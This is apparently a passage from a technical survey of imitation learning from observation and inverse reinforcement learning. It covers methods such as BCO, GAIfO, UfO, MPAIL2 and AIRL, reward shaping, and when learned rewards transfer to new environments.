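| Goals from demonstrations | Reaching target states that a second policy picks or predicts from the demonstration | Errors in the targets compound too |
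| Reward engineering | A fixed measure of closeness to the demonstration | Results depend on the choice of measure |
| Distribution matching | A divergence between the states or transitions of the learner and those of the expert | Many versions assume that the learner can make every transition the expert makes |

### Inferring the actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, introduced the best-known method for inferring actions, BCO. It works as follows:

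1. Let the learner act at random in its environment, and record each state, action and next state.
2. Use this record to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates P(a | s, s'), the probability that action a was the one that led from s to s'.
3. For each pair of consecutive states in the demonstration, take the model's most probable action as the label.
4. Clone the labeled demonstration in the usual way.
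5. If more practice is possible, run the cloned policy, add its experience to the record, and go back to step 2.

BCO therefore minimizes the same surrogate loss as ordinary cloning, but with inferred actions in place of the demonstrator's actual ones. Its errors compound as they do in cloning, and wrongly inferred actions add to the problem.

The inverse dynamics model uses only the part of the state that describes the learner's own body. For a robot arm that has to touch a target, this part includes the joints but not the target. One model can then serve many tasks, and the learner can finish practicing before it receives any demonstration.

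Torabi and colleagues tested BCO on four simulated tasks. Practice took 1,000 steps for balancing a pole on a cart and 500,000 for Ant, the four-legged robot. With ten demonstrations, GAIL and a feature-matching method needed at least 40 times as many steps to perform as well as BCO, even though they had the expert's actions. BCO equaled the expert at balancing the pole and came close to GAIL on Ant, but did worse than the other methods at driving a car up a hill to a target. The optional fifth step improved the results but reduced BCO's advantage in the number of steps needed. On Ant with five demonstrations, it added between 0.6 and 3.4 million steps, depending on the setting.

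Random practice is also inefficient, because an agent acting at random may rarely reach the demonstrated states. *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) drops the random phase and trains the inverse dynamics model and the policy at the same time. It also treats BCO as a semi-supervised problem, where only some of the data have labels, to prove guarantees on how well BCO imitates.

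BCO did badly in a later comparison, *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), in which the learner's gravity, density or friction could differ from the expert's. It reached high returns in only two settings, both on Ant, and one of those had no mismatch. On the other robots BCO failed even without a mismatch, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation. The paper suggests that BCO failed because accurate inverse dynamics models are hard to learn and cloning errors compounded.

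Latent-action methods do most of their learning before any practice. Burnwal and colleagues describe a version by Edwards and colleagues in which the program learns a small set of codes, called latent actions, to account for the changes of state in the demonstrations. It trains a policy to choose among these codes so that the predicted next state is close to the one the expert reached. The program then needs a little practice to learn which real action corresponds to each code. In the corridor, a single code meaning "one cell to the right, unless there is a wall" would cover the whole demonstration. The method assumes that a small set of codes is enough, which may not hold when actions are continuous or very numerous.

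### When several actions explain the same step

Walking and running right have the same effect on the agent's position in the corridor, so the demonstration 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, … fits both. By Bayes' rule, the inverse dynamics model learns

P(a | s, s') = π₀(a | s) P(s' | s, a) / Σ_b π₀(b | s) P(s' | s, b)

where π₀ is the policy that the learner followed in practice. For the step from cell 2 to cell 3, P(s' | s, a) is 1 for walking and for running, and 0 for going left. What remains is how often the learner walked and ran in practice. The label therefore depends on the learner's habits and not on the expert's behavior.

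If practice was random, both actions have a probability of 1/2, and which one becomes the label depends on small chance variations in the data. If "run right" is the label in every cell, the cloned policy always runs, and its return is 5.29 instead of 7.29. Running in cell 4 accounts for 1.46 of the 2 points lost. Repeating the procedure reinforces the error, because a policy that always runs adds only runs to the record, and the next inverse dynamics model therefore gives running a higher probability.

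In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) trace the problem to an assumption that the transition function is injective, meaning that different state-action pairs never lead to the same next state. They write that this rarely holds in practice. BCO needs only that different actions in the same state lead to different next states, but the corridor violates even that.

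### Rewards based on distance

A method that scores states doesn't have to name the expert's actions. The simplest score compares the learner with the demonstration step by step:

rₜ = −distance(sₜ, sₜᴱ)

where sₜᴱ is the expert's state at step t. This reward is easy to compute, but it also requires the learner to copy the expert's timing. Suppose a learner starts in cell 3 of the corridor and has the usual demonstration from cell 1. It could reach cell 4 in one step, for a true return of 9. But the expert was in cell 2 at step 1 and in cell 3 at step 2, so the tracking reward is highest if the learner steps back to cell 2 and follows the demonstration from there. Its true return is then 7.29.

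Distances between raw images mean little, so methods for video first train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Burnwal and colleagues describe several of these methods. Sermanet and colleagues train time-contrastive networks on videos of the same event from different viewpoints. The encoder learns to give similar embeddings to images of the same moment and different embeddings to similar-looking images of nearby moments. The reward is based on the distance between the embeddings of the learner's images and the demonstration's. Goo and Niekum instead train a network to put the frames of a demonstration in the right order, and use it to reward the learner for the share of the task it has completed.

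Another way to relax the timing is to compare each of the learner's states with the nearest state anywhere in the demonstration. But a learner that stays in cell 1 of the corridor forever then has a distance of 0, because the expert was once in cell 1. Chen and colleagues fix this by adding the distance from each of the expert's states to the nearest of the learner's, which is three cells when the expert is in cell 4 and the learner never leaves cell 1. They don't need reinforcement learning, because their simulator is differentiable and they can adjust the policy by following the gradient of the distance through the physics.

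Optimal transport handles coverage in one calculation. It gives the learner's states and the expert's states equal total weight, then finds the way to move the learner's weight onto the expert's states that minimizes the total of weight moved times distance. The reward for each of the learner's states is minus that state's contribution to the total. The motionless learner would score badly, because most of its weight would have to move from cell 1 to cell 4.

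Rewards of this kind can still favor the end of a task over the beginning. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of putting a pen in a box, where an agent can earn much of the reward by moving its empty hand to the box. One method they describe combines optimal transport with a changing discount factor. The factor starts low, so only the early steps count, and rises as the agent masters them.

Ordinary optimal transport also ignores the order of the states. Suppose the expert walks clockwise around a ring of four cells and the learner walks counterclockwise. Over each full lap they visit the same cells equally often, so the transport cost is zero, even though the learner never makes any of the expert's moves.

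Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, use a version called bicausal optimal transport that does account for order. It matches the two processes as they unfold, and the matching at each step may not depend on either one's future. The distance is the lowest expected value of Σₜ γᵗ c(xₜ, yₜ) over all such matchings, where c is the cost of pairing the expert's state x with the learner's state y. They show how to compute its gradient with respect to the policy. The gradient has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with an implicit reward for each of the learner's transitions:

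r(y, y') = Σₓ λ(x | y) α(x, y, y')

Here λ(x | y) is the probability that the best matching assigns the expert's state x to the learner's state y. The α are dual variables, as GAIL's costs are, and enforce consistency between the matching and the learner's transitions. The algorithm recomputes the matching before each update, so the implicit reward changes whenever the policy does.

Accounting for order brings back some of the penalty for differences in timing. If both processes are deterministic, only one matching is possible, and the bicausal distance is the discounted sum of the step-by-step distances. A learner that follows the expert's path through the corridor one step late is one cell behind at steps 1, 2 and 3, so the distance is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 2.44.

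### GAIfO: a discriminator for transitions

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) adapted GAIL to demonstrations without actions. The method, GAIfO, gives the discriminator a state and the next state instead of a state and an action. These transitions are enough to distinguish the clockwise walker from the counterclockwise one, and using them doesn't require the learner to match the expert's timing.

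The theory uses an occupancy measure for transitions, which adds up the ways of getting from s to s':

ρ(s, s') = Σ_a ρ(s, a) P(s' | s, a)

With the expert labeled 1, the objective is

min over π of max over D of { E_E[ln D(s, s')] + E_π[ln(1 − D(s, s'))] }

and the policy's reward is −ln(1 − D(s, s')). (The paper labels the expert 0, as Ho and Ermon did.) Training alternates as in GAIL, and the best discriminator is again a ratio:

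D(s, s') = ρ_E(s, s') / (ρ_E(s, s') + ρ(s, s'))

The main proposition is the counterpart of Ho and Ermon's theorem, and its proof follows the same steps. Suppose inverse reinforcement learning may use any cost that depends on transitions, with a penalty ψ on the cost. Running it, and then reinforcement learning on the resulting cost, gives the same transition occupancy as minimizing ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) directly.

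The result is weaker than GAIL's because several policies can share a transition occupancy. Torabi and colleagues accept this on the grounds that imitation from observation aims to reproduce the expert's effect on the environment, not its exact actions. They also leave out the entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon's proof used to guarantee a single solution. Without it, the recovered cost may have optimal policies that don't match the expert's transitions, so the proposition shows only that the matching policies are among the optimal ones.

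Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO against BCO, time-contrastive networks and GAIL on simulated tasks, and averaged ten trials of each. When the states were short lists of measurements, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, which had the expert's actions. It beat the other two methods by a large margin in most tests. BCO did very well at balancing a double pendulum but poorly at hopping and walking, where an early mistake can prevent the agent from ever taking a proper step. Time-contrastive networks also did poorly at hopping and walking, and Torabi and colleagues suggest this is because the motion is repetitive while the reward depends on matching a particular state at each time.

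A second set of tests used images as states. GAIfO did worse than the expert, which had been trained on exact measurements, but as well as an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward from the same kind of images. GAIfO therefore probably fell short of the expert because of the images rather than the lack of a reward.

### Costs that leave no trace in the states

The corridor learner that always moves right but runs half the time makes the same transitions as the expert at the same times, so ρ and ρ_E are equal and GAIfO's D is 1/2 on every transition they make. Walking and running both earn a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the reward does not discourage running. The learner keeps losing 1.0 of true return, whereas GAIL would correct the running.

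GAIfO and GAIL differ only when different actions have the same visible effect. They give the same rewards to the learner that steps left 10% of the time, because each action it takes in a cell leads to a different next cell.

More demonstrations would not help GAIfO with the runner. When a learner matches the expert's transitions perfectly, the imitation gap that remains is

(1 / (1 − γ)) Σₛ,ₛ' ρ_E(s, s') Σ_a [p_E(a | s, s') − p(a | s, s')] R(s, a)

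where p_E(a | s, s') and p(a | s, s') are the probabilities that the expert and the learner used action a to get from s to s'. In the corridor, the expert always walked and the learner walked half the time, so the inner sum is half the difference between the rewards for walking and running, or 0.1. Multiplying by 10 gives the gap of 1.0.

The gap is zero if the true reward depends only on the states before and after each action, because the differences in probability then cancel. It is also zero if each transition has only one possible action behind it. Otherwise, a state-only demonstration has no information about the part of the reward that depends on how the agent got from one state to the next, such as fuel, wear or effort. An experimenter who knows that effort matters can add a penalty for it by hand, but this brings back some of the reward design that imitation was supposed to avoid.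 (The problem is the missing data, and is separate from the choice to learn a reward that depends only on states, which is possible even when the demonstrations include actions.)

Burnwal and colleagues describe how Yang and colleagues measure the missing information directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two agents' state-action occupancies equals the divergence between their transition occupancies plus the average divergence between p_E(a | s, s') and p(a | s, s'). Yang and colleagues call the second term the inverse dynamics disagreement. For the expert and the half-time runner, the total is ln 2, and all of it comes from this second term. Computing the disagreement would require the expert's actions, so their method minimizes an upper bound on it along with GAIfO's objective.

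GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL in the simulated tasks, which suggests that the true reward in those tasks depended little on anything missing from the transitions. The tasks are therefore a weak test of this problem.

### Training through a forward model

Instead of choosing a label for each transition, Gavenski and colleagues train the policy with a forward dynamics model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. Their method, UfO (short for Unsupervised Imitation Learning from Observation), has two stages. In the first, it alternates between two updates:

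1. Adjust the policy so that, in each state of the demonstration, the forward model predicts the expert's next state from the policy's action.
2. Run the policy and adjust the forward model to predict what really happened.

The policy's loss is the distance |s' − G(s, π(s))|, where G is the forward model. It uses no expert actions, real or inferred. The second stage briefly trains the policy against a discriminator that takes the sequence of state changes over a whole episode.

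The table shows scores from five simulated tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Each score is an average over 10,000 starting conditions that did not occur in training.

| Method | Inverted pendulum | Hopper | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UfO | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| GAIfO | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| BCO | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

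UfO averaged 1.02, compared with 0.66 for GAIfO and 0.59 for BCO. Two of the newer methods came close to UfO, averaging 1.01 and 0.99. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, UfO scored 1.03 after the first stage and 1.05 after the second, so the forward model accounted for most of its performance there. HalfCheetah was also the only task on which BCO beat GAIfO, so inferring actions, as BCO does, is not always the weaker approach.

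UfO avoids the arbitrary labels that an inverse dynamics model produces when several actions have the same effect, but it cannot identify which of those actions the expert used. In the corridor, the predicted next cell is correct for both walking and running, so both have a loss of 0. The discriminator can't distinguish them either, because both produce the same change in state.

### When the learner's body is different

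Ignoring the demonstrator's actions can also help. Suppose the corridor robot has its wheels on backwards, so that the command "left" moves it right and both "right" commands move it left. A policy that clones the expert's recorded actions pushes against the left wall forever and earns nothing. BCO would learn through practice that only "left" leads from cell 1 to cell 2, label the demonstration with the commands that work on this robot, and earn the full 7.29. GAIfO would reward the same transitions and could find the same policy.

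This works only if the learner can make the same transitions as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator jumped from cell 1 to cell 3, no command would reproduce the jump. An inverse dynamics model would still output an action for it, though it would have no relevant training data. GAIfO would give the jump a high reward that the learner could never collect. Burnwal and colleagues list several remedies. One is to match only the states the demonstrator visits, not the transitions, but this fails for the walkers on the ring. In another method, by Lee and colleagues, one policy picks a target state from the demonstration, possibly skipping ahead, and a second policy moves the robot towards it. Both policies get a reward when the robot reaches the target, so the learner can skip parts it can't reproduce.

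Third-person video adds another difficulty, since the demonstrator's states and the learner's may not be the same kind of data. Burnwal and colleagues describe two approaches: translating the demonstrator's states into the learner's, and learning features that are the same for both. The learner can then use the methods above on the translated states or shared features.

*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) presents a system that helps people give demonstrations a robot can follow. Demonstrators move a hand-mounted gripper, which records positions but no robot commands. An inverse dynamics model infers the command for each movement, and a forward model predicts where that command would take the robot. If the prediction is far from where the person moved, the movement is probably infeasible. For the jump from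 cell 1 to cell 3, the inferred command might be "run right", but the forward model would predict cell 2. The system turns the prediction error into a feasibility score between 0 and 1. It shows the scores on a screen after each demonstration, makes the handle vibrate during infeasible movements, or does both. It also leaves low-scoring data out of the cloning loss.

Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks for a real robot arm: moving a peg past an obstacle and inserting it, and tracing a circle. With ordinary BCO and no feedback, the robot never completed the peg task and traced the circle successfully in 26.7% of trials. With both kinds of feedback and the feasibility filter, it succeeded in 90% of peg trials and 88% of circle trials.

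With the full data, the better demonstrations explain nearly all of the improvement, since success was still 88% on both tasks without the filter. When the researchers trained only on the first half of each person's demonstrations, when people were still adapting to the feedback, the filter raised success from 32% to 76% on the peg task and from 36% to 64% on the circle task. Practice may also have contributed to the effect of feedback, because everyone gave the demonstrations without feedback first.

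Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, apply a similar idea to GAIfO without a model of the robot's dynamics. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the transitions that the robot makes during training. A transition that the network reconstructs badly is unlike anything the robot has done, so it gets a low feasibility weight f. The discriminator's objective becomes

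E_E[f(s, s') ln D(s, s')] + E_π[ln(1 − D(s, s'))]

and setting its derivative to zero gives

D(s, s') = f(s, s') ρ_E(s, s') / (f(s, s') ρ_E(s, s') + ρ(s, s'))

When f is 0, D is also 0 on any transition the learner makes, so the reward −ln(1 − D) is 0. The learner therefore gets no reward for transitions that look infeasible.

Early in training, the learner has tried few movements, so even feasible ones can look infeasible. In a test using a moving point with a speed limit, the average weight after 100 rounds of training was 0.14 for feasible demonstrations and 0.02 for infeasible ones. After 3,000 rounds the averages were 0.92 and 0.14. The weighted method reached the goal in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for plain GAIfO.

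Takebayashi and colleagues then used 30 human demonstrations to train a four-legged robot in simulation to walk to an object and pick it up. The learned policy gave commands to an existing walking controller. With the object in random positions, the weighted method succeeded in 85.8% of simulated trials and GAIfO in 35.4%. On the real robot, with the object in one of three fixed positions or a random one, the weighted method succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and GAIfO in 6. The demonstrators deliberately included movements that were hard for the robot, such as fast reaches and steep tilts, so the weighted method's advantage would probably be smaller with more careful demonstrations.

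### Learning a reward on a real robot

Methods that score states usually need a lot of practice, which is hard to get on a physical robot. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reports the first system of this kind to learn to handle objects from camera images on a real robot without pretraining. The system, MPAIL2, learned from a human operator's demonstrations with the commands removed, and it had no task reward or simulator.

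MPAIL2 compresses each observation into an embedding z and learns a world model, a forward dynamics model that predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. It learns a reward r(z, z') by maximizing

E_E[r(z, z')] − E_past[r(z, z')] − a penalty on steep changes in r

The second average covers all of the robot's past experience, so early failures still count as examples of what not to do. This helps keep the reward from becoming constant as the policy improves, a problem that occurs in GAIL. Before acting, MPAIL2 uses the world model to simulate many action sequences, scores each with the learned reward and an estimate of later returns, and favors the best.

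The table shows success rates on three tasks, each averaged over three training runs. The diffusion policy, a modern form of behavioral cloning, had the operator's actions. The reinforcement learning baseline, RLPD, had both the actions and a reward.

| Method | Pushing a block | Picking and placing | Putting a mug on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best checkpoint | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| MPAIL2, last checkpoint | 62% | 68% | 35% |
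| MPAIL2 without planning, best checkpoint | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| Cloning with a diffusion policy | 94% | 12% | 34% |
| RLPD | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues chose the best checkpoint (a copy of the system saved during training) afterwards by its success rate, which a user without success labels could not do. At the last checkpoint, MPAIL2 was well behind cloning at pushing a block and about equal to it with the mug. It had a large lead in picking and placing at both the best and last checkpoints, and training took under 40 minutes. One reason for the lead is that MPAIL2 learned to try again after missing a grasp, while the cloned policy tended to carry on with the rest of the motion.

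RLPD's failure doesn't show that rewards are useless here, because it had the same short practice time as MPAIL2 and came second at pushing a block when it had exact positions instead of images. MPAIL2's world model was essential in every real-robot test, and a version that kept the learned reward but had no world model never succeeded.

MPAIL2 can also learn without seeing all of the demonstrator's state. In one test, the demonstrations came only from a camera fixed to the table, without the wrist camera or the robot's joint positions. At its best checkpoint, MPAIL2 pushed the block with 63% success, compared with 26% for behavioral cloning, which was also given the demonstrator's actions. The video showed the same robot doing the task, so the result doesn't yet extend to videos of people.

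Han and colleagues also moved a trained system to a related task, such as pushing the block in the opposite direction. In pushing, its best checkpoint reached 90% success after 20 minutes, compared with 88% after 50 minutes for a system trained from scratch. In picking and placing, the best checkpoints reached 94% for the transferred system and 53% for the new one. By the last checkpoint, the transferred system was only slightly ahead in picking and placing, at 47% compared with 43%, and was behind in pushing, at 64% compared with 80%.

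## Does a learned reward still work when the environment changes?

A cloned policy stops working if its actions start to have different effects. A reward describes what to achieve instead of how to act, so an agent in a changed environment could train on it again and find new actions. Abbeel and Ng therefore called the reward the most transferable definition of a task, and economists infer preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it. A model that only summarizes how Danes buy cars therefore has little data on what they would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline made most citizens better off, raised more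 revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

This argument works for the true reward, but a learned reward is only one of many that fit the demonstrations. Rewards that lead to the same behavior in one environment can lead to different behavior in another.

### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive number is one. Another is reward shaping, which adds a term to each transition from s to s':

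R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. To see why shaping is harmless, add up the extra terms over an episode. Every Φ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel:

Σₜ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy that starts in s₀ gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

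Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that unless we know more about the environment, any other change to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look best. Suppose a designer tries to help the agent in the corridor by adding a reward of 3 for each step from cell 2 to cell 3. From cell 2, walking on to cell 4 is now worth 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.1, but stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8. Shaping avoids this because the step back loses about as much reward as the step forward gained.

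Shaping helps designers but makes it harder for inverse reinforcement learning to identify the reward. A reward and its shaped versions have the same optimal policies, and also the same soft-optimal policies, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). We therefore can't distinguish them using demonstrations from one environment, however many we have. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) explains that if the expert is soft-optimal and we know its policy exactly, shaping is the only ambiguity left. In the corridor, such an expert's action probabilities put eight constraints, two per cell, on the reward's 12 numbers, which leaves only the values of Φ in the four cells free.

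*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application. Ambiguity from shaping is therefore harmless when the reward is used to train a policy in the original environment.

### Exchanging two commands in the corridor

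Let Φ be the expert's values in the corridor: 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Shaping the true reward with this Φ gives:

| Cell | Walk right | Run right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.54 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.71 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.90 |

Each number is the action's advantage, which here measures how much worse the action is than the expert's. An agent trained on this table in the original corridor learns to walk right everywhere, as it should.

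If the effects of "left" and "walk right" are swapped and "run right" works as before, the best policy is to choose "left" at every step, for a true return of 7.29. But "walk right" is still the only command the table doesn't penalize, so an agent that trains on the table pushes against the left wall in cell 1 forever and has a true return of 0. A cloned policy would do the same. The table gives −0.73 for "left" in cell 1 because that command used to run into the wall, but it now leads to cell 2.

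If the agent stored Φ separately and recomputed γΦ(s') − Φ(s) from the cell it actually reaches, "left" would earn 0 and the agent would get the full 7.29, because the shaping theorem holds for any dynamics. But the old demonstrations don't determine the reward for this transition, because "left" never led from cell 1 to cell 2 in the original corridor. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward can take any value on an impossible transition without affecting behavior.

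The state-only reward "1 in cell 4" also still leads the agent to the goal. It can't penalize running, though, so "left" and "run right" are equally good ways to get there under this reward. The true return ranges from 5.29, if the agent always runs, to 7.29, if it never does.

A shaped reward can also fail when the discount factor changes. Let Φ be 20 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. Entering cell 4 earns 18, each further walking step there earns −1, and stepping out earns −19. With the original discount factor of 0.9, entering from cell 3 and staying is worth 18 − 9 = 9, the same as under the true reward. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes it worth 18 − 99 = −81, so the agent does best to stay out of cell 4.

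### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method, AIRL, to learn a reward without the shaping. Training alternates between a discriminator and a policy, as in GAIL, but the discriminator has a special form:

D(s, a, s') = exp f(s, a, s') / (exp f(s, a, s') + π(a | s))

Here π is the learner's current policy, which is already known, so f is the only part of the discriminator that has to be learned. The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln π(a | s). The second term is an entropy bonus, so maximizing this reward is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

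This form also makes the final discriminator informative, unlike GAIL's. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2, so exp f equals π and f equals log π_E(a | s). For a soft-optimal expert, this is the soft advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). But like the table above, a reward of this kind favors the expert's old actions even after their effects change.

AIRL therefore splits f into two parts:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

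After training, g is the reward to reuse, and h has absorbed the shaping. The argument that g recovers the true reward goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that the true reward r depends only on the state. Then Q − V is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).
2. At the end of training f equals this, so g(s) − h(s) + γh(s') = r(s) − V(s) + γV(s').
3. Consider the difference h − V. If s can lead to two different next states, the difference must be the same at both, because everything else in the equation depends only on s.
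4. If links of this kind connect all the states, h − V is the same everywhere, and g equals r plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues call the requirement in step 4 the decomposability condition. The corridor satisfies it, because cell 1 can lead to cells 1 and 2, cell 2 to cells 1 and 3, and cell 3 to cells 2 and 4.

In a ring of four cells where the agent has to move one cell clockwise or counterclockwise at every step, every move switches between odd and even cells. No cell leads to both kinds, so no link connects the two groups. If Φ is 1 in odd cells and −1 in even cells, shaping adds −1.9 to the reward in every odd cell and 1.9 in every even cell. The shaped reward still depends only on the state, and it fits the expert's behavior just as well. If the true reward is 1 in cell 1 and the next robot can stand still, it will stop in cell 2 or 4 instead of cell 1.

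Fu and colleagues state two theorems about state-only rewards. The first is that if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are decomposable, any state-only reward that explains the expert's policy equals the true reward up to a constant. Such a reward therefore leads to the right policy under any dynamics. The second is that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. Its proof uses a three-state example in which two actions exchange their effects, much like the altered corridor. The second theorem is too strong as stated, because a reward with shaping computed from the actual next state also works under all dynamics. The example only rules out rewards that depend on the state and action.

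### The AIRL experiments

The first test used small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only state 0 gave a reward. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. A version in which the reward term g could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues then changed the dynamics and trained new policies on each learned reward. The policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal, while those trained on the action-dependent one did only slightly better than a random policy.

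In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The route led left around a wall during training and right around it afterwards. The state-only version of AIRL was the only method that consistently reached the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to follow the old route into the new wall. The policy learned by GAIL, used in the new maze without further training, scored −29.9.

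A third test trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only AIRL reward, the robot learned a new gait, turning to face forward and crawling on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. With the policy transferred from GAIL, it did not move forward and scored −58.8. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward was useful but far from a full substitute.

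The comparison with GAIL is uneven because only the AIRL agent could practice with the damaged body. Agents trained on action-dependent rewards are a better control. They also practiced in the new environment and still failed, so practice alone doesn't explain AIRL's success. AIRL also got some help from using a linear function for g and a neural network for h, which limited how much unwanted detail the reward could contain.

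When nothing changed between training and testing, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well. Each had 50 demonstrations.

| Task | GAIL | AIRL, reward may depend on actions | AIRL, state-only reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

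The state-only version, which is the one that transfers, scored less than half as much as the other version on Half-Cheetah. Restricting the reward to the state can therefore make imitation worse in the original environment.

### Do AIRL's assumptions hold?

The first theorem doesn't cover tasks with costs that depend on the action, and even when the true reward depends only on the state, it can fail if the dynamics are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Each state can lead to both, so the decomposability condition holds. But since actions have no effect, the expert's behavior gives no information about which state it prefers, and a reward of 1 in state 1 fits as well as a reward of −1 there. The theorem's proof shows that the *expected* potential is the same after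 every action, then treats the potential as equal in every possible next state, which is valid only in deterministic environments.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. Those studies attributed this to the decomposability condition or questioned the proof that AIRL recovers the reward. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou replace the condition with rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. This roughly means that the expert ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts. They prove that large random transition tables almost always satisfy this condition, and conclude that unstable reinforcement learning caused the poor transfer. They therefore learn the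 reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, then train in the new environment with one that also reuses old data, and report that this combination significantly improves transfer.

The remedy may well help, but the new condition doesn't guarantee transfer, because the two-state environment satisfies it and demonstrations from that environment still can't determine the sign of the reward. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou assume that each state has a single best action, which would exclude this case, but they write that their results don't depend on that assumption.

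### Demonstrations from several environments

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the expert in more than one environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that a reward can be recovered up to a constant from two soft-optimal experts who share it but have suitably different dynamics or discount factors, even if the reward depends on actions as well as states.

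The original corridor and the one with exchanged commands are a suitable pair. Any remaining ambiguity in the reward would have to be shaping in both corridors at once. "Run right" has the same effect in both, so the two potentials must equal a single function Φ. "Left" leads to the cell on the left in one corridor and the cell on the right in the other, so Φ must have the same value in those two cells. Applying this to each cell in turn shows that Φ is constant. The experts' action probabilities therefore determine the whole reward up to a constant, including the penalty of 0.2 for running.

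In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) extend such results to any number of experts and to approximate knowledge of the dynamics. They note that the demonstrations could come from one expert who adapts as its environment changes, for example when friction or the weight of an object varies. They also prove that identification can fail when the state includes exogenous variables, which the agent's actions don't affect. For example, an expert who likes rain behaves the same as one who doesn't if neither can change the weather.

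These results assume that we know the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a learned reward can fail badly when we have only a sample of the experts' behavior. To the two-state example, they add a second environment in which the agent's actions have very little effect. The two environments together formally identify the reward, but the true reward with its sign reversed makes both experts almost optimal, so a method with finite data could easily return it. In a third environment, where actions have a large effect, an agent with the reversed reward tends to leave the state it should stay in.

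In practice, it therefore matters how much the environments differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference by the angles between the sets of shaping terms that the environments allow. If the angles are large enough, a reward that fits every expert closely enough transfers to any dynamics. For a single expert, they prove a more limited guarantee that covers small changes to the dynamics.

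If demonstrations are hard to collect, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that a learner who can set the dynamics freely can recover the reward as fully as theory allows after only a logarithmic number of experiments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies the more realistic case where the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments. Its method estimates which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain, and selects it for the next demonstration.

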